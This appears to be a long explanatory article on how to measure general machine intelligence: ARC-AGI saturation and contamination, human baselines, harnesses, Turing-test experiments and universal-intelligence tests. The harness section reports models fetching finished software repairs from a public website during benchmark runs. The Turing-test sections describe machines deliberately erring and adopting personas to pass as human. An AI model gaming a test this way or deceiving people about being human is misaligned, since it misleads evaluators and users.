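# How to measure general machine intelligence, and which humans to measure it against

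## What a test of general intelligence has to fix: tasks, time and a comparison group

General machine intelligence is a single machine's ability to handle many kinds of problems, including kinds its builders never prepared it for. Researchers commonly use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for a machine whose range matches a person's. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, arrived at it independently in 2001. Nobody has settled how to measure general machine intelligence. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, argue that people often underestimate or overhype today's systems because there is no clear measure.

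A tester has to choose the tasks, decide how time counts and pick the people to compare the machine with. The most common choice of tasks is a fixed task set, a list of questions or problems that is the same for every examinee and is scored by the share of correct answers. In an interactive test, the examinee acts, sees the result and can learn from it before acting again. Fixed task sets are easy to run and repeat, but a high score on one is weak evidence of generality. The two ARC-AGI benchmarks show this well, because their designers tried hard to avoid the usual weaknesses.

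### The rise of the ARC-AGI scores

ARC-AGI-1, which François Chollet introduced in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of grids in which an unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The examinee must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no language or specialist knowledge, each is meant to be unique, and those used for official scores are kept secret.

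Machines did badly for years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the secret puzzles, and the record was still only about 34% in early 2024, although language models had grown more than ten-thousandfold over that period. Late in 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model reached 88%. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report this history in *ARC-AGI-2* and present a harder successor, with larger grids and puzzles that combine several rules. The best system scored 3.0% on it in May 2025. By December 2025 ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the benchmarks, had verified scores of 37.6% for a commercial model and 54% for a system built around a different commercial model. In November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

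At that height the tests stop being useful for comparison. Ten entries in the foundation's table share exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the earliest of them from June 2026. This is saturation: the best systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer tells them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, require two things of a saturated benchmark. The top models must be statistically alike, and their scores must be close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. They measure the likeness with an index,

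S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them, which is roughly the gap that chance alone would produce. When the gap between the scores is small relative to SE, S is near 1. On ARC-AGI-1 the top five scores are equal, so S is exactly 1. On ARC-AGI-2 the top five scores range from 93.8% to 95.8%, and S is about 0.96 for a test of 100 tasks at the index's default settings.

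The same calculation also gives about 0.96 for ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, when the top five scores ranged from 3.0% down to 1.6%. Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation when the leaders are indistinguishable but far from the ceiling. The index should therefore be reported alongside the scores. Nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined showed saturation, and the older ones showed more of it.

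Saturation is different from human-level performance. Models can outscore people on a test and still differ from one another in their scores. A test can also saturate below the top of the human range. Chollet and colleagues point out that able people solve over 97% of ARC-AGI-1. A machine's score of 98.5% therefore cannot show whether it equals those people or far exceeds them.

Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a system's training data, is harder to detect. Keeping the test secret keeps out exact copies but not close ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer could produce close copies: have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. A model trained this way has already seen puzzles similar to most of the secret ones,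 so it has much less to work out during the test. The foundation believes something like this has happened, whether deliberately or not. Its best-known evidence is a small detail in how Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved ARC puzzles. The model referred to the colours by their correct names, although its prompt contained only integers and never mentioned ARC.

The foundation says it does not know how much this helped, and also credits the newer models with a real ability to adapt to unfamiliar tasks. I see no way to tell from the scores alone how much of the rise came from each, and apparently no one else does either.

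Hidden test data may protect benchmarks less than testers hope. Akhtar and colleagues found that it made little difference to saturation, but the evidence is thin because only four of their 60 benchmarks had hidden test data.

The remaining weakness is narrow coverage, which educational testers call construct underrepresentation. NCME's *Assessment Glossary* defines this as a test's failure to capture important aspects of what it is intended to measure. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, both grid-puzzle tests, but only 7.78% on their interactive successor, ARC-AGI-3. Newer models closed that gap by September, but during those two months readers could not have detected it from the grid-puzzle scores alone. Coverage is worse in other areas. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests of attention, learning, social cognition and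 metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking).

### Time as a limit, a stopping point and a unit

A time budget is a cap on the time, actions or attempts that an examinee gets, and changing it can reverse a comparison between people and machines. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 153 people questions about pictures. People got 66.9% right when they saw a picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of the 20 models in the study, 13 scored higher than people did with the brief view, and six scored higher than people did with unlimited time.

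Machines also work within budgets, often measured in computation rather than minutes. The o3 preview scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at about $20,000 per task.

A tester can instead design a test that gives a score whenever it is stopped. The examinee works through tasks while the tester keeps a running estimate of its ability, which is rough after a minute and better after an hour. An ordinary three-hour exam stopped after ten minutes gives a mark only for the opening question. This design is useful when the tester doesn't know the examinee's speed and so can't tell beforehand whether a millisecond or a week would be a fair time limit.

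Task difficulty can also be measured by how long the work takes people, with no limit on the machine's time. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, sorts its tasks into difficulty bands by human hours. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) used the 45 tasks in the two hardest bands, one to four hours and over four hours, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed between 36 and 38 of them per run. The evaluation group METR similarly defines a system's time horizon as the length of task, in skilled human working hours, that the system completes half the time.

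Such a unit is only as reliable as the human timings behind it. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the average time people take on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle as about 5 minutes, while Chollet and colleagues, who work for the same foundation, give it as 2.7 minutes.

### Which people, and which number

The reference population is the group of people a tester wants to compare the machine with, for instance all adults. The human baseline is a figure, such as the median score, from the people actually tested, and it stands in for that population. The baseline can be far from what the population would score. Two people tried ARC-AGI-1's secret puzzles early on and scored 97% and 98%. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and their colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 people on the public puzzles, and the average was 76.2% on the training set and 64.2% on the evaluation set. The public evaluation puzzles are, if anything, easier than the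 secret ones, so the choice of people probably accounts for much of the difference. A machine that scored 80% would be well below the early human baseline but well above the later evaluation-set average.

One study of one group can produce several baselines. Chollet and colleagues recruited 407 people to try candidate puzzles for ARC-AGI-2. People solved 66% of the test grids they attempted. Grouped by puzzle, 75% of attempts succeeded. Every puzzle in the final test was solved by at least two people, which gives the often-quoted 100%. That figure describes the group's combined results, not any one person's score, and it was guaranteed because the designers discarded puzzles that fewer than two people had solved.

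Many benchmark papers give no human baseline. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports on picture-question benchmarks and found that 52 had none, while another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, lists what readers need to know about a human baseline: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, how long they had, and how their test differed from the machine's.

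Once there are human scores, a tester can use them in different ways. Suppose ten people play a game and score

12, 20, 26, 31, 38, 42, 55, 70, 90 and 240.

The player with 240 is an expert. A machine plays the same game and scores 60.

The median is the middle of the ordered scores. With ten people it lies halfway between the fifth and the sixth, at 40. The machine's percentile is the share of the group that it beats, here seven people out of ten, so it stands at the 70th percentile. A normalised score is a raw score rescaled with a human baseline, most simply by division, and it depends heavily on which baseline goes underneath:

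| Human baseline | Baseline score | Machine's normalised score | "Human level"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the ten | 40 | 150% | Yes |
| Mean of the ten | 62.4 | 96% | No |
| Second-best person | 90 | 67% | No |
| Expert | 240 | 25% | No |

The machine has one score from one game, so whether it has reached human level depends entirely on which row it is compared with. The mean and the median give different results because a single expert raises the mean by about 20 points and barely changes the median. Some testers also subtract the score of random play from both the machine's score and the human score before dividing. If random play earns 10 points, this raises the machine's score relative to the median to 167% and lowers its score relative to the expert to 22%.

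A percentile is norm-referenced, meaning it gives a position within a group. National Academies Press' *Glossary* adds that testers usually design norms to represent some larger population, which ten players of one game hardly do. If the person who scored 55 had scored 65 on a better day, the machine would have dropped to the 60th percentile. A criterion-referenced score describes what the examinee can do, regardless of what others can do. If clearing the game's opening level takes 50 points, a score of 60 shows that the machine can clear it, and that stays true if ten professionals replace the original players. However, the score doesn't show whether clearing the level is impressive.

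Another drawback of criterion-referenced scales, according to Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, is that scales for different abilities have no common unit. It is fair to measure both how many numbers an examinee can remember and how well it reasons about its own reasoning, but the two scales alone don't show how a score on one relates to a score on the other. A human reference group can supply that link, which is one reason testers still compare examinees with people, despite the difficulty of choosing which people to use.

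### The harness and "the same conditions"

A language model takes in text or images and produces output. To act in a test, it needs a harness, which is software that passes it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this agent harness from the evaluation harness, which runs the tasks and grades the results. It treats a test of an agent as a test of the model and agent harness together.

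Estimates of how much the harness matters differ widely. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which changing only the harness lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. Liu and Han found a much smaller effect when they ran seven models through three widely used coding harnesses. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, a control that earlier comparisons lacked. Swapping the harness typically changed the outcome of about as many tasks as a rerun did. The largest exception was a 14-point difference on one model.

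These findings are largely compatible. Liu and Han compared three mature coding harnesses on coding tasks, while the 34-point falls came from switching between a coding harness and a generalist one. Liu and Han also cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A poor fit between harness and test can evidently give a good model a low score, and the choice among harnesses that fit usually matters less.

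People and machines should be compared under the same conditions, which Burnell and colleagues define as the same instructions, response format and access to tools. They note that matching access to tools is difficult because psychologists normally take tools away from people to isolate an ability. A memory test for historical events, for example, measures something else if the examinee can search the internet. They compare crediting a model with what its harness adds to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. At a minimum, they recommend giving people whatever tools the machines will have.

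That remedy is only partial. A code interpreter is of little use to someone who cannot program. Web access can change the task altogether. In Liu and Han's early runs, two families of models fetched the finished repair from a public website in 71% of their attempts, and the researchers then cut the connection. Eyesight and screens can also affect human scores. On V\*, a benchmark of small details in large pictures, the published human score is 98.95%, but people in Kang and colleagues' study scored 60.6% at best, with two answers to choose from. The comparison is approximate, but a likely reason for the gap is that some details were too small to make out on a fixed-size screen.

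Memory is the most awkward case. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with a harness that carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its hidden reasoning from turn to turn. The people who took the test had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had just been thinking. The model's score therefore differs by about 37 points depending on whether whoever runs the test treats preserved reasoning as an extra tool or as the equivalent of the memory every person has.

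## The Turing test: five minutes with an average interrogator

To keep conditions equal, the Turing test examines a person and a machine side by side, with both answering the same questioner over the same text link. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

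### The game and the forecast

Turing started from a parlour game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part. In the usual modern version, the witnesses are one machine and one person, and both claim to be the person.

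The test is interactive, and the interrogator can ask about almost anything that people discuss in writing. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum 34957 plus 70764. The witness takes about half a minute over the sum and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing explains that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

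Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an "average interrogator" would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. His criterion for the game itself was that the interrogator should be wrong as often with the machine as with the man, so the 70% figure is not a pass mark.

Any result depends on both the interrogators and the human witnesses, who are the reference population. Turing said little about either beyond describing the interrogator as average and the witness as a man. He did not say whether the interrogator should know anything about computers, or whether interrogator and witness should share a background.

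### Choosing between a machine and a person

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen first ran a simpler version with a single witness, described in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). Participants talked for five minutes with either a person or a program and then judged which it was. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time, and real people only 67% of the time. A score of 54% is hard to interpret in this version because the score to match depends on how often real people are judged human.

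In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) returned to the design with two witnesses. In 2025 they tested 126 psychology students (mean age 21) at UC San Diego and 158 workers (mean age 39) from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator saw two chats on a split screen and had five minutes to decide which was with a human. A typical chat had only eight messages.

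Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two prompts. The short one told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied useful background, such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to act as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers had picked this persona after trying five prompts and seven models, so the results show what models can do with a good prompt rather than a typical one.

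The table gives each system's win rate, the share of games in which interrogators chose it as the human. The last column comes from a later replication with longer conversations.

| System and prompt | Students, 5 min | Online workers, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Online workers, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
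| Llama 3.1 405B, short prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

In each game, the interrogator chooses either the machine or the person as the human, so their win rates add up to 100%. Interrogators who cannot tell the two apart will pick the machine half the time, so a perfect imitation would score 50%. GPT-4.5 scored 73%, which means interrogators chose it over a real person in nearly three games out of four.

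Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so they were not guessing. They evidently noticed some difference between it and the real people, and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen accept that in one sense GPT-4.5 therefore failed to be indistinguishable from people. They still count the result as a pass, arguing that people also differ in how human they seem, and that a machine can outdo most of them at this as it might at writing poetry.

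When a system's win rate is closer to 50%, whether it passes depends partly on the number of games. Jones and Bergen count a system as failing if its win rate is significantly below 50%. With the short prompt, GPT-4.5 won 42% of its 76 games among online workers, and the shortfall from 50% could be chance. The same rate over several hundred games would have been a clear failure. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that interrogators could detect a machine at all, and they could.

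The choice of people matters at least as much. Turing's forecast amounts to a win rate of at least 30%. With the short prompt, both GPT-4.5 and Llama reached that rate among the online workers but not among the students. Even ELIZA came close among the online workers, winning 20 of its 73 games when 22 would have met the threshold. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students did better because they could ask each other about campus lunch spots and the latest slang. The students also asked more logic and mathematics questions. But students questioned students and workers questioned workers, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the students were better judges or just easier to recognise as people.

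### More time and chosen judges

When the replication required 205 online workers to talk for a full fifteen minutes instead of five, both models still won more than half the time. Llama won 56% of the time, compared with 65% among the online workers in the earlier study, though a drop of that size could easily be chance. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 after OpenAI withdrew the older model, won 59%.

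*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules for a far more demanding version. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. A committee with one member for each side and one neutral member chooses three judges and three human witnesses whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews the computer and each of the three witnesses for two hours, for a total of 24 hours of interviews.

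To pass, the computer must be taken for a human by at least two of the three judges. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. The ranking is rather like the 50% mark in a three-party test, because it measures whether the computer seems as human as most of the people it competes with. With only three judges, though, the result depends heavily on luck. If the judges could not tell the four candidates apart, their order would be arbitrary, and a perfect imitation could come last.

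We can't tell from the existing experiments how much more accurate specially selected interrogators would be. Each of Jones and Bergen's interrogators met GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt at most once, so its 73% success rate could mean that it fools everyone about three times in four, or that about a quarter of people always catch it. If such people exist, they are hard to identify in advance, because neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy. Jones and Bergen suggest testing experts in AI or psychology, rewarding correct answers, and letting interrogators practice with feedback.

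### Average and exceptional intelligence

The bet relies on three carefully chosen people. *Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) argues that Turing's "average interrogator" is the average verdict of a jury rather than a person. The averaging is meant to cancel out individual errors, as when astronomers average many measurements.

Kabbach argues that the intelligence Turing wanted to imitate was also average. In 1943 Turing reportedly told colleagues he wanted "just a *mediocre* brain". Ordinary people misspell words and get sums wrong, so interrogators can identify a machine that never does. Kabbach calls the pursuit of correct and exceptional performance "artificial smartness", and concludes that systems like ChatGPT are unlikely to pass because their developers have good reason to avoid mistakes. At the first Loebner Prize contest, a Turing-style competition held in 1991, judges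 even repeatedly mistook a woman for a computer because she knew so much about Shakespeare.

Jones and Bergen's results fit this diagnosis fairly well. GPT-4.5 did badly until its prompt told it to behave like a particular, rather ordinary young person. Interrogators who judged a witness human because it didn't know something were among the most accurate. Bergen explains in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making human mistakes rather than by showing knowledge.

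Kabbach's prediction has proved less accurate than the diagnosis. Kabbach did not rule out that a language model could pass, but thought that getting one to make normal human mistakes would be a serious scientific challenge and require new training data. A prompt turned out to be enough. Kabbach's answer to earlier passes is that a conversation may never reach a subject where normal and correct behaviour differ. Most of Jones and Bergen's interrogators stuck to small talk, so this answer may also apply here. But it can be used to dismiss almost any pass unless someone specifies beforehand which subjects the interrogator must raise.

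A machine can also fail the test without being exceptionally intelligent, as ELIZA did when it performed about as badly as GPT-4o.

GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% also doesn't look like average human behaviour, which should score 50%. The model apparently matched the interrogators' idea of a person better than the real people did. Kabbach's own account helps explain this. Witnesses competing to seem normal act as they think a normal person should, so the test ends up measuring an ideal of normality.

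### A Turing test without people

Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, replace the people in both roles with machines. Take two systems, A and B. One copy of B acts as the judge and talks to an unknown partner. Half the time the partner is another copy of B, and half the time it is A with instructions to imitate B. A passes against B if

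Pr(B judges correctly) ≤ 1/2 + ε,

where ε is a small allowance for doing better than chance. B is both the judge and the thing to imitate, just as people are in Turing's version. When A passes, Mitropolsky and colleagues write A ≥ B. The hope is that a more capable system can pass for a less capable one but not the other way round.

These pairwise results don't automatically produce a ranking, because A may pass against B, and B against C, while A fails against C. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that passing is transitive under certain conditions, but they do not claim that current models meet them. With ε set to zero, transitivity held in just under 60% of cases. They therefore also give each model an overall score, the average of how often it fools the others and how often it judges correctly.

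The 2,160 trials used nine language models that were available in April 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 0.77, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.75 and GPT-5.4 at 0.73. Ministral 8B, a small model, came last at 0.45. The test has no list of questions, yet its ranking matches that of a well-known index of conventional benchmarks, apart from two swaps between neighbouring models.

GPT-5.4 was the best imitator, fooling the other models 91% of the time, but as a judge it was right only 55% of the time, mainly because it rarely recognised itself. In 32 of 39 trials, it decided that another copy of GPT-5.4 was a different model. Opus 4.6 recognised itself in 39 of 40 trials, but it also mistook GPT-5.4's imitation for another Opus in all 40.

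In smaller experiments, Mitropolsky and colleagues also varied the length of the conversation. When Gemini imitated Opus, Opus judged correctly 40% of the time after one exchange and 90% of the time after three or more. Ministral did not get better at judging Gemini in longer conversations. If the same is true of people, a longer Turing test will mainly help interrogators who already know what to ask.

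Without a human comparison, these scores don't show where people would stand. They also depend on which other models take part.

### Whether the test measures intelligence

A common objection is that the Turing test rewards deception and a convincing style, which are not the same as intelligence. Much of the evidence supports this. Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often explained their verdicts by citing the witness's language, such as a typo. The strongest evidence is that the persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%. The underlying model was the same, so greater intelligence is unlikely to explain the increase.

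Style also matters when the judges are machines. In one variant, Mitropolsky and colleagues told the judges to ignore style and identity and to ask at least one question of substance. Opus had spotted Gemini's imitation in 22 of 40 trials, but with these instructions it did so in 1 of 25. Against Qwen3 32B, a much weaker model, its successes fell from 24 out of 25 to 7. Asking Opus to pose harder questions raised that to 15. Most of the other pairs changed much less, so style explains some of the results but not all. Mitropolsky and colleagues do not claim that their scores measure general intelligence.

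Jones and Bergen reply that the machine is competing with a real person, so to pass it must seem more human than about half the people it meets. They conclude that a model can fail for superficial reasons but needs more than superficial tricks to pass. This seems too strong, because if an interrogator judges by typos and tone, a machine can pass by getting those right. Their reply better supports the claim that passing requires a minimum level of ability. The machine has to keep up with whatever the interrogator brings up for five or fifteen minutes, and interrogators usually identified ELIZA as a machine.

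Turing claimed less for the test than many of its critics suppose. He acknowledged that a machine might fail because it thinks very differently from a person, and he called this objection very strong. He replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does well. On that view, passing is evidence of intelligence but failing shows very little, so GPT-4o's score of 21% is no reason to think it less intelligent than ELIZA.

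The test is also an unreliable way to track progress, because interrogators compare each witness with what they currently expect of a machine. Some of them picked ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. They had presumably come to expect politeness from using recent chatbots, in which case those newer programs helped ELIZA pass as human.

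## The anytime intelligence test: a score without a human population

A Turing test score depends on who asks the questions and what they currently expect of a machine. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined a score that involves no people. They started from the idea that an intelligent agent does well in a wide range of environments, and they included every environment a computer could simulate.

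### Every computable environment at once

The agent can be a person, an animal or a program. It takes turns with the environment, which supplies an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. A chimpanzee that sees a ball in one of three boxes, and gets a banana for pressing the matching button, is an agent in a very simple environment. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

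Here π stands for the agent and μ for an environment, and the sum Σ runs over all computable environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ if the two keep taking turns forever. Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on an agreed computer, the reference machine. The environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with each extra bit of complexity, so simple environments count most. Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

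Suppose there were only two environments, a button game that takes 2 bits to describe and a maze that takes 5. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A earns 0.8 in the button game and 0.2 in the maze, which gives 0.8/4 + 0.2/32 = 0.206. Agent B earns 0.4 in the button game and a perfect 1.0 in the maze, which gives 0.4/4 + 1.0/32 = 0.131. A scores well above B, although B has mastered the harder environment.

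Nobody can compute Υ for a real agent, because there are infinitely many environments and each runs forever. K is also uncomputable. To prove that a program is the shortest, a tester would have to rule out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will eventually produce the right output.

### Five repairs

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, tried to turn the definition into a test that someone could run. Sampling environments at random and stopping after a while would not be enough, because they estimated that the 16 or so environments of 4 bits or less would carry about 95% of the weight. Many of those would be useless, such as one that always gives the same observation and reward.

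The anytime intelligence test first replaces K with a complexity that counts running time, adapted from a measure by the mathematician Leonid Levin. This complexity is the program's length plus the logarithm of its slowest response time. A 20-bit program that needs at most 1,024 steps to respond to any action has a complexity of 20 + log₂ 1,024 = 30 bits. The search for the least complex program can now end, because once the tester has found one of 30 bits, the tester can rule out any program that takes more than 2³⁰ steps to respond. The calculation covers only a fixed number of turns, because over unlimited turns the tester might never find the slowest response. Slow environments also count as more complex, so the examinee is unlikely to wait hours for a reply.

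If rewards are always positive, an agent that acts at random can score more by acting more. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore also let rewards range from −1 to 1 and accept only balanced environments, in which random behaviour earns zero on average. This gives zero a fixed meaning without a human baseline. In one of their examples, pressing the button under a white ball earns 1, the button under a black ball earns −1, and the button under an empty cell earns 0. Random pressing averages 0, always pressing the first button happens to average 0.5, and an agent that follows the white ball earns 1 every time.

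To tell agents apart, an environment must also offer, at every point, at least two sequences of actions that lead to different total rewards within a set number of turns. This rules out dead ends where the agent's actions no longer matter. It still allows irreversible mistakes, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe want to keep because mistakes in real environments often can't be undone. Ordinary draughts fails the condition because a player can reach a position in which every move loses. Giving more points for losing slowly would fix that.

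If a test runs for a fixed physical time and the score is the average reward per action, an agent can raise its score by guessing quickly until it has a lucky streak and then stopping. The fix is to count only the agent's earliest actions, and the fraction counted equals the fraction of the available time that had passed at its last action. If an agent takes 20 actions in the first 15 seconds of a minute and then does nothing, only its first five actions count. An agent that stops after a single lucky guess scores zero.

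The last repair adapts difficulty to the examinee. Computerised tests for people already do this, but they rate each question's difficulty by how earlier examinees did on it, so the rating is relative to that population. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe instead measure difficulty by the calculated complexity of the environment.

### A test that can stop at any moment

The full procedure combines these repairs in a loop:

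1. Set the difficulty ξ to 1 and the time slot τ to one microsecond.
2. Pick an unused environment with a complexity between ξ − 1 and ξ. If none is left, raise ξ by 1 and look again.
3. Let the agent act in it for time τ, and record its average reward r.
4. Change the difficulty to ξ + ξr/2 and the time slot to 1.5τ, then return to step 2.

Whenever the tester stops, the score is the average of all rewards recorded so far. In step 4, a reward of 0.5 at difficulty 8 raises the difficulty to 10, and a reward of −0.5 lowers it to 6. If an agent failed on purpose to return to easy environments, those failures would count towards its average.

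Starting at a microsecond penalizes slow examinees. Under the rule in step 4, the first 35 environments each last less than a second, and together they take about three seconds. After roughly ten minutes the examinee has finished 48 environments. A person who needed a second to react would score zero in the first 35, so even perfect play in the other 13 would bring the average to only 0.27. A fast program could earn rewards in nearly all 48. The penalty shrinks as the test goes on, and a tester who knows roughly how fast the examinee is can start with longer slots. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also give a version that counts turns instead of seconds. An examinee that does badly on the timed version but well on the untimed one is probably intelligent but slow.

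The test scores an agent by its average reward and treats the difficulty the agent reached only as supplementary information. But the test also raises the difficulty whenever the agent does well, which tends to push every agent's rewards towards zero. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect able agents to keep earning some reward, because complex environments contain simple patterns that an agent can exploit. They had not confirmed that this holds for their own complexity measure.

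The same project later tested a prototype on a small group of people and on Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, *Comparing Humans and AI Agents*, 2011). Each examinee moved around a space of a few cells that also contained two moving objects, Good and Evil, and had to work out from the rewards which one to stay close to. The people and the algorithm scored about the same.

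Q-learning cannot hold a conversation or plan a journey, so the result counted against the test as a universal measure. The people could make little use of their language, general knowledge or experience of other people, none of which the algorithm needed. Members of the project responded by proposing environments containing other agents, which a random choice of simple programs would almost never produce. Later researchers sampled from games that people had made instead of from all computable tasks.

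### Whose computer sets the weights

A long-standing objection to universal intelligence is that the weights depend on the reference machine. An environment that takes a short program to describe in one programming language can take a long one in another. Suppose that on a different machine the maze from the earlier example takes 2 bits and the button game takes 5. Agent A's score falls to 0.075 and agent B's rises to 0.263, so their ranking reverses although neither has changed its behaviour.

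The standard reply is that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translation program, so an environment's complexity on two machines can differ by at most the length of the translator, however complex the environment is. A translator of a few hundred bits hardly matters for a description of a million bits. But universal intelligence puts nearly all its weight on descriptions of a few bits, which can be far shorter than the translator.

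Another reply is to rely less on the simplest environments. Bill Hibbard suggested excluding environments below some minimum complexity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that nobody knows where to set the minimum, and that the test would then not work for examinees of low ability. Their test moves an able agent on to more complex environments, which should make the choice of machine matter less the longer the test runs. They also recommend building environments in a language with no obvious bias.

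These replies help if the reference machine is sensible, but they include no criterion for a sensible machine. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the difficulty cannot be removed in general. With an unlucky or malicious choice of machine, even AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal of an intelligent agent, behaves very badly. They concluded that this kind of intelligence score is entirely subjective.

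### A language model as the reference machine

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, accepts that some choice of machine is unavoidable and picks a language model. The test revives the C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998. Examinees continued letter series such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and the difficulty of a series depended on the shortest and fastest program that produced it on a minimal computer. People's C-test scores correlated strongly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. The C-test's reputation suffered when fairly simple programs built for IQ tests did reasonably well on them.

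A minimal computer has no knowledge, so to it a list of English kings is a long string of arbitrary letters. To a language model, "the kings and queens of England" is a short and complete description. The new test measures the length of a description by how improbable the model finds it. A phrase to which the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs 10 bits. An item's difficulty is

Kt = cost of the cheapest hint + log₂(tokens used),

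where the hint must be enough for the reference model to continue the sequence correctly, and tokens are the word fragments it reads and writes in doing so. The cost is calculated with the start of the sequence already in view, so the hint only has to supply what the visible terms leave out.

A second model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, builds each item by writing a rule and checking that it gives the same sequence each time. It also looks for rival rules that fit the visible terms but continue differently. For instance, the series a, b, b, c, c is unacceptable because one simple rule continues it with another c and a different one with d. If a rival is about as simple as the intended rule, the examinee has to see more terms. Finally, the reference model must complete the sequence when given some hint. A fairly weak model can make very hard items this way, because running a rule is much easier than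 working it out from the sequence. Of 151 items, 51 passed all the checks with Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, as the reference model.

One of the 51 items cycles through Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week. The examinee sees 13 terms, which include only four tastes: sweet, sour, salty and bitter. Qwen3-14B failed with the hint "basic tastes" because it left out umami, going from bitter straight back to sweet. It succeeded with the hint "5 basic tastes". That hint adds 31.6 bits to the item's difficulty, and the 1,184 tokens the model used add 10.2 bits, for a total of 41.8 bits. Leaving out umami was also the examinees' most common mistake.

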